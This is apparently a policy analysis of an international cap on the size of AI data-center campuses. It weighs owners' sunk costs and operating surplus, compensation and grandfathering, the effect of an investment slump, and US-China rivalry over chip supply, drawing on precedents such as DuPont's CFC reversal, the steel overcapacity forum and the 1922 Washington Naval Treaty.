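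Vernon developed his theory to explain the nationalizations of oil and mining companies, but outcomes varied even in those industries. Chile nationalized the copper mines of two American companies in 1971. Kennecott, which had built up allies at home and abroad, won nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no Chilean allies, got nothing. The theory has held up less well in manufacturing. Eden and colleagues cite Stephen Kobrin's finding that companies kept their bargaining power, particularly in high-technology industries, because host countries wanted a continuing supply of new technology. Foreign car makers in Mexico gained bargaining power after they arrived, as they formed ties with local suppliers and customers.

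The owner of an AI campus cannot move the buildings or the grid connection, but can truck the chips away, and the site loses value quickly without new ones. A government that demanded too much of the owner would soon be left with an outdated campus. Stargate UAE, the clearest case of a foreign investment, depends on American chips and models, so the Emirates would gain little leverage by waiting for it to open. In the United States, the largest owners are domestic companies, which can influence the government through voters and political donations and also have the option of building abroad.

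Governments may also have more bargaining power before construction than Vernon's theory implies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that companies should be willing to pay at least double the US price of electricity to open a site a year earlier. An authority that can approve a project quickly could therefore ask for a size limit or inspections in exchange.

A deeper problem with using Vernon to argue for a cap is that the governments he described wanted a larger share of what the mine earned, so they needed it to keep working. A state that can tax a campus heavily likewise has one more reason to keep it open. The obsolescing bargain helps with rules that leave a site running, such as monitoring or a standstill on expansion, but it might make a rollback less attractive to the government that would have to order it.

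### DuPont and the cap on CFCs

Incumbents don't always oppose limits on their own product. The standard example is DuPont, the American chemical company that dominated the market for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol committed its parties to cutting them. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the market at $2.7 billion a year in 1988.

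DuPont at first opposed limits on CFCs. After two chemists proposed the link to ozone in 1974, the company asked for a delay of two or three years and warned that the industries involved contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed more than 200,000 people. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why it changed sides. Consumer pressure and then a US ban ended most use of CFCs in American spray cans, while European producers kept selling them. American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market, and their excess capacity kept inflation-adjusted prices flat for more than a decade. DuPont was developing substitutes, but customers would not buy these more expensive products while cheap CFCs were available. In the early 1980s it stopped funding the research.

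In 1985 British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont's scientists concluded that further growth in CFC production would do serious damage, and in September 1986 the company endorsed international limits. By then it expected strict rules in the United States anyway. An international limit would also bind its European competitors and create a market for substitutes. DuPont expected to sell these at five to ten times the price of CFCs, with fewer rivals and better margins.

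DuPont itself later said that it committed in 1988 to ending CFC production because of the scientific consensus, more than two years before governments agreed to do the same. The science clearly mattered, since the change of policy followed it closely. But the commercial motive also fits the timing, and it explains some things that the science can't, such as why *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, an article setting out the company's view, urged all nations to ratify the Protocol faster. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, restarted the work in 1986, and spent over $45 million in 1989 alone, more than any competitor.

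DuPont had invested in CFCs for decades, so its case counts against the idea that past spending ties a company to its product. It fits the operating-surplus argument very well, because the CFC business earned so little that DuPont had little to lose. Owners of AI campuses seem to have more to lose. On the Carnegie figures, a gigawatt site could take in more each year than the whole CFC market was worth, even after adjusting for inflation.

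Owners also have no equivalent of the expensive substitute. An owner might hope that a cap would make computing scarce and raise its price, but rivals could respond by building more small sites, so only very large sites would be scarce. If training on one site gives a real advantage, a company with a grandfathered gigawatt campus would have something newcomers could never build, and it might well support a cap on those terms. The exemption would be worth much less if developers learn to train across several sites.

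One of DuPont's motives does apply to campus owners. After the spray-can ban, DuPont wanted its foreign competitors to face the same restriction. Campus owners would have the same reason to support an international cap, but only if they expected a domestic one, and Washington has shown no sign of imposing one.

The chemical industry could accept a freeze on CFC production quite early, but it accepted deep cuts only with time to adapt. DuPont's internal review recommended holding production at its existing level, and European producers accepted a limit only if it left room for some growth. Maxwell and Briscoe report that companies that used CFCs mainly wanted to avoid making their existing equipment obsolete. When governments discussed a full phase-out, DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years to the 10 that the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted.

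### Exempting sites, paying owners, giving notice

Grandfathering would remove most of the resistance from owners of finished campuses, since they would keep their surplus. But it would also exempt the sites that most worry advocates of a cap, and encourage owners to rush construction. If a treaty exempts every site that opens before a certain date, meeting that date is worth $20 billion to the owner in the example, who could profitably spend nearly that much on extra crews and temporary generators. A year or two of public negotiation would give the fastest builders time to finish several more campuses. Drafters could avoid this by exempting only sites already running when talks began, but everyone with a half-finished campus would be furious and would have a strong case for compensation.

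An exemption also has to specify what it covers. If it covers a site's power, the owner can keep adding computing capacity by installing better chips. If it covers only the chips already installed, it ends when those chips are retired, which for most sites would be before the early 2030s. Owners would be much less willing to accept this, but it would delay the cap at existing sites instead of exempting them permanently.

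A government could keep the cap strict and compensate owners to reduce their resistance. At $60 billion per gigawatt, the most the example allows, full compensation under a 1 GW cap would have come to about $17 billion for the 280 MW above the limit in November 2026. For the 4.1 GW expected above it by the end of 2028, the bill could reach nearly $250 billion, more than a third of what the largest US companies planned to spend on computing in 2026. Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay some of the world's richest companies to stop doing something governments had judged dangerous. Compensation could also encourage more building, because an owner who expects to be paid in full has no reason to fear a cap.

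Advance notice is probably the least expensive remedy, because an owner can move its surplus chips elsewhere. If it had to close the example campus on opening day and only then start on new buildings, the chips would sit idle for about two years, which is how long Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate a typical US project takes from approval to first operation. The owner would lose $24 billion of earnings and pay $10 billion for the new buildings, a total of $34 billion. With two years' notice, it could put up the new buildings first, and the loss would fall to about $10 billion plus the cost of the move. This works only if the treaty allows new sites below the cap and the owner can find power for them, which is already the hardest part of building a data center. The large campus would also keep running for those two years, which some advocates of a cap think may be the dangerous ones.

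### Standstill and rollback

Money already spent is much less of an obstacle to a standstill than it seems. Owners would keep the surplus from their finished buildings, and those with the largest campuses would be protected from rivals who wanted to overtake them. Half-built sites are the exception. Several campuses under construction would each cost more than $40 billion to finish, and stopping one after the buildings are ready costs the owner about 50 percent more than cancelling it at the planning stage. Drafters could reduce the problem by letting owners finish what they have started, but that would raise the size of the largest campus. The more serious opposition would come from chip suppliers, builders and others whose income depends on the next campus. Their stake depends on the pace of construction, and it has grown from roughly 1 percent of US GDP to 2 percent in about a year.

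For a rollback, the argument from past spending is mostly right if it is based on the surplus rather than the sunk cost. Owners have far more to lose after a campus opens than before, and each new building adds people who would share the loss. The cost also depends heavily on how much notice companies get. At $10 billion per gigawatt, rehousing the surplus chips would cost about $3 billion for the campuses running in November 2026 and about $41 billion for those that companies expect to have by the end of 2028. Companies that can raise $670 billion in a year could absorb either sum, but it seems they might accept only the smaller one without resisting.

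## Would a fall in AI investment make a cap easier?

All of these costs assume that a gigawatt campus keeps earning about $12 billion a year above its running costs. If customers bought less computing than owners expected, or if too many companies built at once, prices would drop and that surplus would shrink. Sites whose future earnings no longer cover what they cost to build are usually called stranded capacity, though most of them keep running.

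Suppose the surplus at the $40 billion campus falls to $4 billion a year just as it opens. Over five years the site would earn $20 billion, half of what it cost. Nobody would build another on those terms, so a standstill would cost owners nothing, but closing the finished campus would still cost its owner the $20 billion.

Half-built campuses fall between those already running and those not yet started. Starting a campus from nothing pays only if the surplus is above $8 billion a year. An owner whose buildings are ready needs to buy only the chips, for $30 billion, and will finish if the surplus is above $6 billion a year.

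| Surplus per year | Value of a finished site | Loss if a cap stops a planned site | Loss if a cap stops a site that lacks only chips | Loss if a cap closes a finished site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12bn | $60bn | $20bn | $30bn | $60bn |
| $7bn | $35bn | $0 | $5bn | $35bn |
| $4bn | $20bn | $0 | $0 | $20bn |
| Below zero | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A slump would probably also lower chip prices, which would revive some construction. If suppliers halved their prices, the chips would cost $15 billion, and an owner with empty buildings would fill them even at $4 billion a year.

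An owner loses nothing by closing a site only when the site earns less than it costs to run, and AI campuses are far from that point. Electricity for a gigawatt of IT power, including cooling, costs roughly $700 million a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, while annual revenue is about $24 billion on the Carnegie figures. Even if staff and maintenance brought running costs to three times the electricity bill, revenue would have to fall by about 90 percent before the owner saved money by switching off. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, doubling the price of electricity reduces the lifetime value of a 100 MW site, about $10 billion, by only $441 million.

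Debt makes little difference here. An owner that can't pay its lenders may lose the campus, but whoever takes it over will want the income. Kulp's *What happens if your neocloud fails?* quotes Mark McDonald, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as saying that when neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing capacity) get into trouble, their assets "don't go away" and will probably just get a new owner and a lower price.

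Some sites stay open even when they run at a loss. The Atlantic Council gives an estimated operating cost of 400 billion yuan a year for the data center clusters in western China, against turnover of 150 billion yuan in 2021. The two figures are hard to compare, since the programme behind the clusters only began in 2022. But vacancy rates stayed high, and companies kept investing because of subsidies and hopes of future demand.

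### What a slump would make easier

At $20 billion per gigawatt, compensation would cost a third as much. Paying owners in full for the 280 MW above a 1 GW cap in November 2026 would cost less than $6 billion, and paying for the 4.1 GW expected by the end of 2028 would cost about $82 billion instead of nearly $250 billion. The 2028 total might be even lower, because owners would abandon some of those projects. Moving surplus chips would also cost less, since a slump would leave other companies with empty buildings and grid connections to rent out.

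Lobbying against a standstill should also weaken, because the most likely opponents, chip suppliers and builders, would already have lost most of their orders for new campuses.

Some campus owners might welcome a limit. The five biggest spenders (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Each might be glad to spend less if the others did too. Competition law would make it risky for them to agree on this themselves, but a treaty could set a limit for all of them.

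Share prices showed a hint of this on 14 September 2026, two days after the head of Anthropic called for slower AI development. Nvidia fell by more than 3 percent, while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, explains that investors had begun to separate companies that need endless spending on AI from companies that could profit by cutting it. But this was only one day's trading, and in November shares in the big technology companies fell along with those of the chipmakers.

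These owners would also have little reason to ask for a facility cap. In a glut they want less computing on the market, and a limit on each site doesn't reduce the total. A halt to all new sites would suit them far better, because it would protect the price of what they already have.

### What it would make harder

Governments don't like to watch large industries fail. If they rescued AI companies by buying stakes or guaranteeing debts, they would become owners or creditors of the campuses that a cap would shrink, and they would bear part of the loss themselves. (A state that owns campuses also has reasons of rivalry to keep them, which the next section covers.)

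The US government showed signs of supporting AI companies in November 2026, well before any large one had failed. President Trump floated a federal stake in Nvidia, according to Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, a column that opposes rescues. The Senate also passed a permitting bill that would make it easier to build AI data centers. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call it a "covert" bailout that helps companies through looser rules instead of cash. Their reading is hostile and the bill has wider aims, but loosening the rules on building is the opposite of a standstill, and it costs a government almost nothing.

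A cash rescue would be harder to afford, because rising public debt is reducing governments' capacity to respond to shocks, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). It would also be unpopular on both the right and the left. Horowitz writes for a conservative outlet, and the demand for "not one dollar more" in Common Dreams' *'Not One Dollar'* comes from a progressive watchdog. A government that had to defend a rescue to both sides could attach conditions, and one of them might be a size limit. Public ownership doesn't always keep a site open. The US Treasury took 61 percent of General Motors in 2009, and the company kept closing plants.

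Cheap resale of chips is a separate problem. If a bankrupt owner sold nearly new chips for a quarter of their price, a buyer could equip a gigawatt campus for $17.5 billion instead of $40 billion, and would make a profit even if the campus's surplus were $4 billion a year. Some of those buyers would be in countries that have no large campus today, so more governments would have to agree to the cap.

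A slump would also remove the sense of urgency. Finance ministries would be dealing with a recession, and the largest campus would stop doubling in size, so a cap would seem to address a problem that had passed. Yet a standstill is cheapest during a slump, though owners would still give up the chance to build after a recovery. If there were a one-in-three chance that the surplus would return to $12 billion, a permanent standstill would cost the owner of a planned campus about $7 billion on average. Owners might ask for a standstill that ends when the market recovers, which would cost them nothing but would prevent almost no construction.

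Finally, a cap could get the blame for the slump. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early November, voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on data centers and the S&P 500 fell by 4.4 percent. Investors had other worries, but part of the fall came from the expectation of limits. Critics would accuse officials who proposed a treaty during such a slump of hurting people's pensions.

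### Fibre, steel and battleships

In the late 1990s American telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for an internet boom that came much later than they expected. Estimates from 2001 and 2002 suggested that less than 5 percent of US fibre was in use. Global Crossing, which had built a network under the oceans and across several continents, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with reported assets of $22.4 billion. At the end of 2003 a company owned by the Singaporean state bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million, after a Hong Kong partner withdrew over American security objections.

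The fibre cables were sold for a tiny fraction of their cost, but hardly anyone dug them up, and the new owners later sold cheap capacity to a growing internet. Nobody used the glut to negotiate a limit on new cables, but this is weak evidence about the politics of a cap because nobody thought fibre was dangerous. The glut is better evidence about resale and what happens to the assets, although chips wear out or become obsolete in a few years while fibre lasts for decades. A campus left idle through a five-year slump would have little worth reviving except its buildings and grid connection.

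Governments have tried to agree on cutting capacity in the steel industry. In 2016 the world could make 737 million tonnes more steel than it needed, about 45 percent of that year's output, and low prices hurt producers everywhere. G20 leaders called for a forum on the problem that September, and 33 economies, including China, set up the Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity in December. They exchanged data on their capacity and subsidies, and in November 2017 their ministers agreed on principles for reducing both.

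China did close a lot of capacity. It had already promised to cut up to 150 million tonnes, set aside 100 billion yuan to help laid-off steel and coal workers, and said in 2018 that it had met the target early. But its steel output rose by more than a fifth between 2016 and 2019, partly because official statistics had not included the output of the illegal furnaces it shut. In 2019 China refused to extend the forum's mandate, and the other members carried on without it. The OECD put the world's excess capacity at about 600 million tonnes in 2024 and expected more than 700 million by 2027.

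The forum's members all wanted less steel on the market, an advantage that talks on a facility cap would lack. Even so, the forum couldn't get them to give up capacity on a schedule, because every government wanted the cuts to happen somewhere else. It also lost its most important member once the worst of the slump had passed. A cap negotiated only because computing was in surplus could also lose important members once the surplus eased.

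The Washington Naval Conference is the best precedent for the view that a fall in AI investment would make a cap easier to agree. By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning fleets of battleships they could hardly afford. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy, Britain had heavy war debts, and the United States was in a severe recession. In May 1921 the US Senate voted 74 to 0 in favor of negotiating naval cuts with the other two.

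When the conference opened in November, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 ships. Fifteen were still under construction, and the United States had already spent more than $300 million on them. The treaty that five powers signed in February 1922 limited every battleship to 35,000 tons, capped each country's total tonnage, and stopped most new construction for ten years. It combined a cap on size, a national limit and a standstill, despite the money already spent.

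The negotiators handled half-built ships one at a time. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, which was almost finished, so the Americans completed two more of their own and the British got permission to build two new ones. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. Navies then put their money into cruisers, because the treaty capped each one at 10,000 tons but didn't limit how many a country could build. Campus owners could similarly get around a facility cap by building more sites that each stay under it.

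The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 saved money for the governments that signed it. That was one reason they agreed, along with settling disputes in the Pacific and replacing an alliance between Britain and Japan that worried the Americans. Private companies pay for most AI campuses, so a cap would save governments nothing and would cost them some tax revenue. The comparison with the treaty would be much closer if governments had rescued the owners and were covering their losses. Public ownership would give finance ministers a reason to want a cap, though a state can keep paying for a long time, as China has for its steel mills and the data centers in its west.

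### How likely is a downturn?

By late November 2026 investors had turned against AI companies, but the companies had barely changed their plans. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that on 25 November the Nasdaq-100 index briefly stood 20 percent below its October record, and an index of chipmakers was 43 percent below its June peak. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, a large neocloud, yielded almost 18 percent, a sign that lenders saw a serious risk of default.

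Spending forecasts still kept rising. The Swiss bank UBS raised its estimate of global AI investment to $1 trillion for 2026 and $1.4 trillion for 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* (2026). Its first forecast for 2028, $1.5 trillion, implies growth of only 7 percent that year. According to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), the rating agency Moody's expects the five biggest US cloud companies and CoreWeave to spend more than $1 trillion between them in 2027. Moody's does not forecast a fall in demand, but it warns that higher borrowing costs could eventually slow the companies with the least financial flexibility.

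Revenue is the weak point in AI investment. Gartner calculates that AI data centers need to bring in $8.5 trillion by 2030 to cover investment, financing and a 12 percent return, but it projects only $3.6 trillion. Owners who accepted a lower return would need less, but the gap is very large. Gartner also warned in October that owners could have to write down the value of more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by 2030. That is about as close as any public forecast comes to an estimate of stranded capacity. Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner* (2026) reports that Gartner still expects infrastructure spending to grow by 53 percent in 2027. Both forecasts could be right if companies overbuild first and write the sites down later.

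Evidence from individual companies is mixed. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its target, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* Google's cloud revenue, however, grew 103 percent in the third quarter, and Microsoft's cloud business grew 48 percent. None of the 180 executives at large US companies surveyed by PYMNTS planned to cut their AI budgets, but the survey ran between May and July, before the worst of the sell-off.

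Delayed projects are common, but many of the delays have little to do with demand. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that, of the proposed campuses above 100 MW announced from 2021 to 2024, 48 percent were uncertain, delayed or stalled by January 2026, and only 3 percent had been cancelled. The institute expects companies to use about a quarter of the power they have planned. Its figures predate the sell-off, so they describe the normal failure rate of ambitious proposals during a boom. UBS has since estimated that construction pauses caused by political limits on building after the midterms could put about 30 percent of the US capacity due in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

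Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have warned mostly about how the boom is financed. The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) examines 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies funded one another. The deals involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. If a company that received the money ran into trouble, the others would lose expected sales and the value of their investments. The Bank of England puts the big cloud companies' financial exposure to AI above $4 trillion (Bloomberg, *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*, 2026). Neither institution has forecast a crash, and both have pointed out that AI investment is supporting global growth.

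Most forecasters expect total AI spending to rise in 2027. In Bank of America's November survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months, but total spending could still rise if one company cut its own. Forecasters disagree more about the years from then to 2030. Gartner expects huge write-downs and the disappearance of more than 80 percent of neoclouds as independent companies, while UBS thinks delays and mergers are more likely than a collapse.

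Neoclouds account for only about 8 percent of AI investment, according to UBS, and they own none of the five campuses above 500 MW. A shakeout among neoclouds would therefore leave those campuses with their present owners. Oracle's Stargate Abilene looks the most exposed of the five, since OpenAI is its customer and the cost of insuring Oracle's debt had reached a record by late November, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta can cover a bad year with income from their other businesses.

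The timing of a slump would matter as much as its depth. If it came in 2027, Fairwater Wisconsin, Hyperion and several other giant campuses would be unfinished. Owners who expected a surplus below $6 billion a year would leave the buildings empty, and a cap of 1.25 GW might then require almost no rollback. If it came in 2029, the same campuses would be full of chips that still earned more than they cost to run, and closing the campuses would cost billions of dollars. The later date is more likely under most of the forecasts above.

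## Does rivalry between states that back their own companies close the window?

A slump would make a cap cost owners less, but governments sign treaties, and they also compare their own losses with their rivals'. A government may reject an agreement that leaves it better off if its rival would gain more.

Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains. Joseph Grieco expressed it in 1988 as U = V − k(W − V). U is how much a state values an agreement, V is what the state gets from it, W is what its partner gets, and k is how much the state minds the gap between W and V. A state with a k of zero cares only about its own result.

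Suppose the United States and China each value the reduction in disaster risk from a cap at $100 billion. The cap costs the United States $80 billion and China $10 billion, so the United States comes out $20 billion ahead and China $90 billion ahead, a gap of $70 billion. The United States refuses if its k is above 0.29, meaning that it minds each dollar of China's advantage more than losing 29 cents of its own. If American campuses then grow until the same cap costs $95 billion, the United States refuses at any k above 0.06. Both countries would still gain from the cap, but a fairly mild rivalry would be enough to prevent it.

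### How a company's loss becomes a national one

A cap of one million H100-equivalents would make SpaceXAI shrink Colossus 2, while Meta and Microsoft could keep adding chips to their largest campuses. Some of SpaceXAI's business would go to them, so the United States would lose less than SpaceXAI would. If the business went to a Chinese company instead, no American company's gain would offset the loss. A government that treats its AI companies as national champions worries mainly about losing business to foreign rivals, and it will defend a company's campus as part of the country's competitive position.

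President Trump has reasoned this way in public, telling CBS in November, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that in the same interview he said he didn't mind guardrails but rejected regulations that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

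Such statements are easy to make, but both governments have also accepted losses to protect their positions. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Before that, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue there, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington now lets it buy. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes this to China's wish to build up its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, China is accepting less computing power now to support Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

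The chip controls also show that a government doesn't always do what the company it backs wants. Washington accepted lost sales at Nvidia because it expected China to lose more. It might accept a limit on its companies' campuses for the same reason, if the limit hurt China more. But a facility cap would hurt the United States more, because the largest sites are American.

Support for staying ahead extends beyond Trump's supporters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, one of whom advised the Commerce Secretary under President Biden, argue that the countries hosting the largest AI sites will shape how people use the technology and what values it carries. They add that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, so a race led by such governments carries a higher risk of catastrophic accidents. On that view, a cap that let China take the lead could make AI more dangerous, even if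 it made every campus smaller.

But they call for "a shift in relative progress" that keeps most AI capacity in democracies, not for the whole industry to go faster. A cap that slowed both sides and left the United States ahead would fit this aim, but not one that brought the largest American sites down to the size of the Chinese ones. Their model also suggests why Washington wouldn't accept a unilateral standstill. It compares ten countries, excluding China, as locations for a 100 MW site, and the United States ranks near the top with the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

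### The levels problem

Any single cap would affect the two countries unequally because their largest sites differ so much in size. Colossus 2 had an estimated 1,475,000 H100-equivalents at the end of November 2026, and Huawei's Horinger campus had 81,000.

Under a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents per facility, Colossus 2 would have to give up 93 percent of its capacity. The five largest American campuses would have to remove about 4.35 million of their 4.85 million H100-equivalents. Neither of the two Chinese campuses above 100 MW would have to remove any chips, and the cap would affect Huawei only by stopping it from finishing Horinger's expansion to 141,000. A facility cap would let American owners move their chips elsewhere, but they would need 44 new sites of the maximum size to house them. Until those sites were ready, the chips that make up most of the American lead would be in storage.

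With a cap of one million, Colossus 2 would lose about a third of its capacity and Stargate Abilene would lose very little, while the other three could grow slightly. If all five ended up at the limit, their combined capacity would be 3 percent higher than it is now, so the cap would in effect freeze it. But Horinger could grow twelvefold from its present size, or sevenfold from the size Huawei plans for early 2028.

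The table shows how a cap at each of four levels would affect the largest site in each country. The 2028 figures assume three million H100-equivalents at Meta's Hyperion campus, slightly below Epoch AI's projection, and 141,000 at Horinger.

| Cap (H100-equivalents) | Largest US site, late 2026 | Horinger, late 2026 | Largest US site, 2028 | Horinger, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Loses 1,375,000 | Can add 19,000 | Loses 2,900,000 | Loses 41,000 |
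| 500,000 | Loses 975,000 | Can add 419,000 | Loses 2,500,000 | Can add 359,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Loses 475,000 | Can add 919,000 | Loses 2,000,000 | Can add 859,000 |
| 1,500,000 | Can add 25,000 | Can add 1,419,000 | Loses 1,500,000 | Can add 1,359,000 |

When the cap lies between the American site and the Chinese one, the American loss and China's room to grow add up to the gap between the two sites, which was 1,394,000 in late 2026. Lowering the cap increases the American loss and reduces China's room by the same amount, so negotiators can choose how to divide the gap but can't reduce it. By 2028 the gap would be about 2,859,000, twice as large. A cap of 1.5 million would freeze the largest American site if the two countries signed today, and would cut the largest one in half in 2028.

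If DeepSeek's planned campus in Inner Mongolia opened at full size, with about 400,000 H100-equivalents, the largest American site would be 7.5 times as big as the largest Chinese one, compared with 18 times now. The difference between them would still have grown, to about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. The gap would therefore be narrower as a ratio but wider as a difference, and each side would probably pick the measure that suited its argument.

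The inequality also looks smaller if a government counts all of a country's chips, not only those at its largest site. Under a cap of one million, American companies could fill many permitted sites and Chinese companies very few. China would gain a right to equally large sites, but the United States would keep most of the world's computing power. That would reassure Washington less if developers can't train a single model across several sites, because the most advanced models would then depend on the largest site and the cap would give away more of the American lead.

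### China's shortage of chips

Room to expand an AI campus is worth little to a country that lacks the chips to fill it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100s. Bringing Horinger up to one million H100-equivalents would take more than that whole year's output and leave nothing for the rest of China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or as much as Huawei's annual total every two weeks.

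The main cause is memory. An AI chip needs fast memory stacked beside its processor, and US export controls limit China's supply of it. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, along with smuggled supplies and slower Chinese substitutes. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese-made fast memory alone. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China makes, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. Huawei's processors are also weaker, and Epoch AI expects them to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

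McGuire reached similar figures in December 2025, putting Huawei at about 4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 on assumptions generous to Huawei. Both estimates depend on guesses about secretive supply chains, but Epoch AI's highest figure for 2026 is only 6 percent. Epoch's figures may even overstate Huawei's position, because Huawei's software is less mature and gets less out of each chip.

A cap of one million would bring China little practical benefit in its first few years, apart from stopping the Americans. That should make it easier for Washington to accept, particularly if the agreement expired or came up for review around 2030. The argument is much weaker for a permanent cap, because Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to rise quickly, narrowing Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, and Huawei plans its first chips with stacked processors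 for 2030.

The answer also depends on export controls. McGuire considered a case in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s, which compute about as fast as H100s, and four Chinese companies share them equally. Each company would have 750,000, enough for a site more than nine times the size of Horinger and almost as large as New Carlisle. He estimated that China's own yearly chip production would not match this many H200s until 2028 or 2029. China could therefore fill a large part of its allowance within a couple of years if Washington allowed the sales and Beijing wanted the chips.

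Neither seems likely at the moment. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy.

### Would the leader want to lock in its lead?

A country that is ahead may want a limit that keeps everyone where they are. Under a standstill agreed in late 2026, the largest American site would be 18 times the size of China's largest, and the United States would have five campuses above 500 MW while no other country had any. If American officials expected China to catch up, a standstill would protect their lead.

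The evidence on Chinese chips weakens the US motive to lock in its lead by treaty. If the best public estimates show Huawei falling further behind until 2030, the United States does not need a treaty to stay ahead. McGuire uses the same evidence to argue for keeping export controls, which limit only China, whereas a standstill would also limit the United States. Washington would probably want to lock in its lead later, after China makes a breakthrough in chips or several campuses like DeepSeek's open, but by then China would have less reason to agree.

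China might still accept a freeze now if it expected to do worse without one. At Horinger's planned pace, the largest American site would go from 18 times the size of the largest Chinese one to at least 21 times by 2028, so a freeze would keep China from falling further behind. If DeepSeek's campus opened, the ratio would fall to about 7.5, and a freeze would keep China from narrowing the gap. A Chinese negotiator would have to know how many good chips DeepSeek could get, and an American negotiator would be trying to guess the same thing.

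### Paying for the difference

A country that loses less from an agreement can compensate one that loses more. Which country would have to do so depends on the type of cap. With a low cap and a rollback, the United States gives up more, so China would have to offer something in return. China has things that Washington wants, such as rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals, whose supply Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* lists among the unresolved disputes between the two countries. With a standstill, China would give up its chance to catch up, so the United States would have to compensate it, most obviously with chips.

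A trade of this kind might let China buy a fixed number of H200s each year if it accepted inspections and kept every site under the cap. Three million H200s would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at Epoch AI's estimated 2026 rate. Washington has changed its chip rules before. The Trump administration had allowed only a much weaker chip, but in December 2025 it announced that it would approve H200 sales. McGuire thinks China had refused the weaker chip as a negotiating tactic to get a better one.

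Washington can be relaxed about a high cap because China has too few chips to fill it, but this offer would give China more chips in return for its consent, so China could start filling it. The United States could limit the damage by selling enough chips for ordinary commercial use but too few for several giant sites, though the parties would then need to count chips as well as check the size of buildings. China's lack of interest in the H200 also makes Washington's offer less valuable.

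Offering access to AI models would be less risky. American companies could sell Chinese customers the use of their best models over the internet, from sites that remain under American control, and Washington could withdraw the service if China broke the agreement. Beijing would see Washington's ability to do that as a defect, because China would depend on its rival for an important technology, which it seems to be trying to avoid by building its own chips. Neither government appears to have made such an offer.

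Officially, the proposed AI talks do not cover chips either. Before the leaders met in September, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks did not include export controls on chips or chipmaking equipment.

### Unequal limits and gradual ones

Another answer to the levels problem is to set a different cap for each country. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. Japan had wanted a higher share but accepted the ratio partly because the Americans and the British promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. Negotiators of a facility cap might allow each American site 1.5 million H100-equivalents and each Chinese site 750,000. If the treaty took effect immediately, no American campus would have to shrink, and Horinger could still grow ninefold.

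Japan's example also shows the weakness of a ratio. Many Japanese naval officers resented the lower number, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. A Chinese government would find it hard to defend an agreement that gave its companies half the American limit, even if they were far from reaching it.

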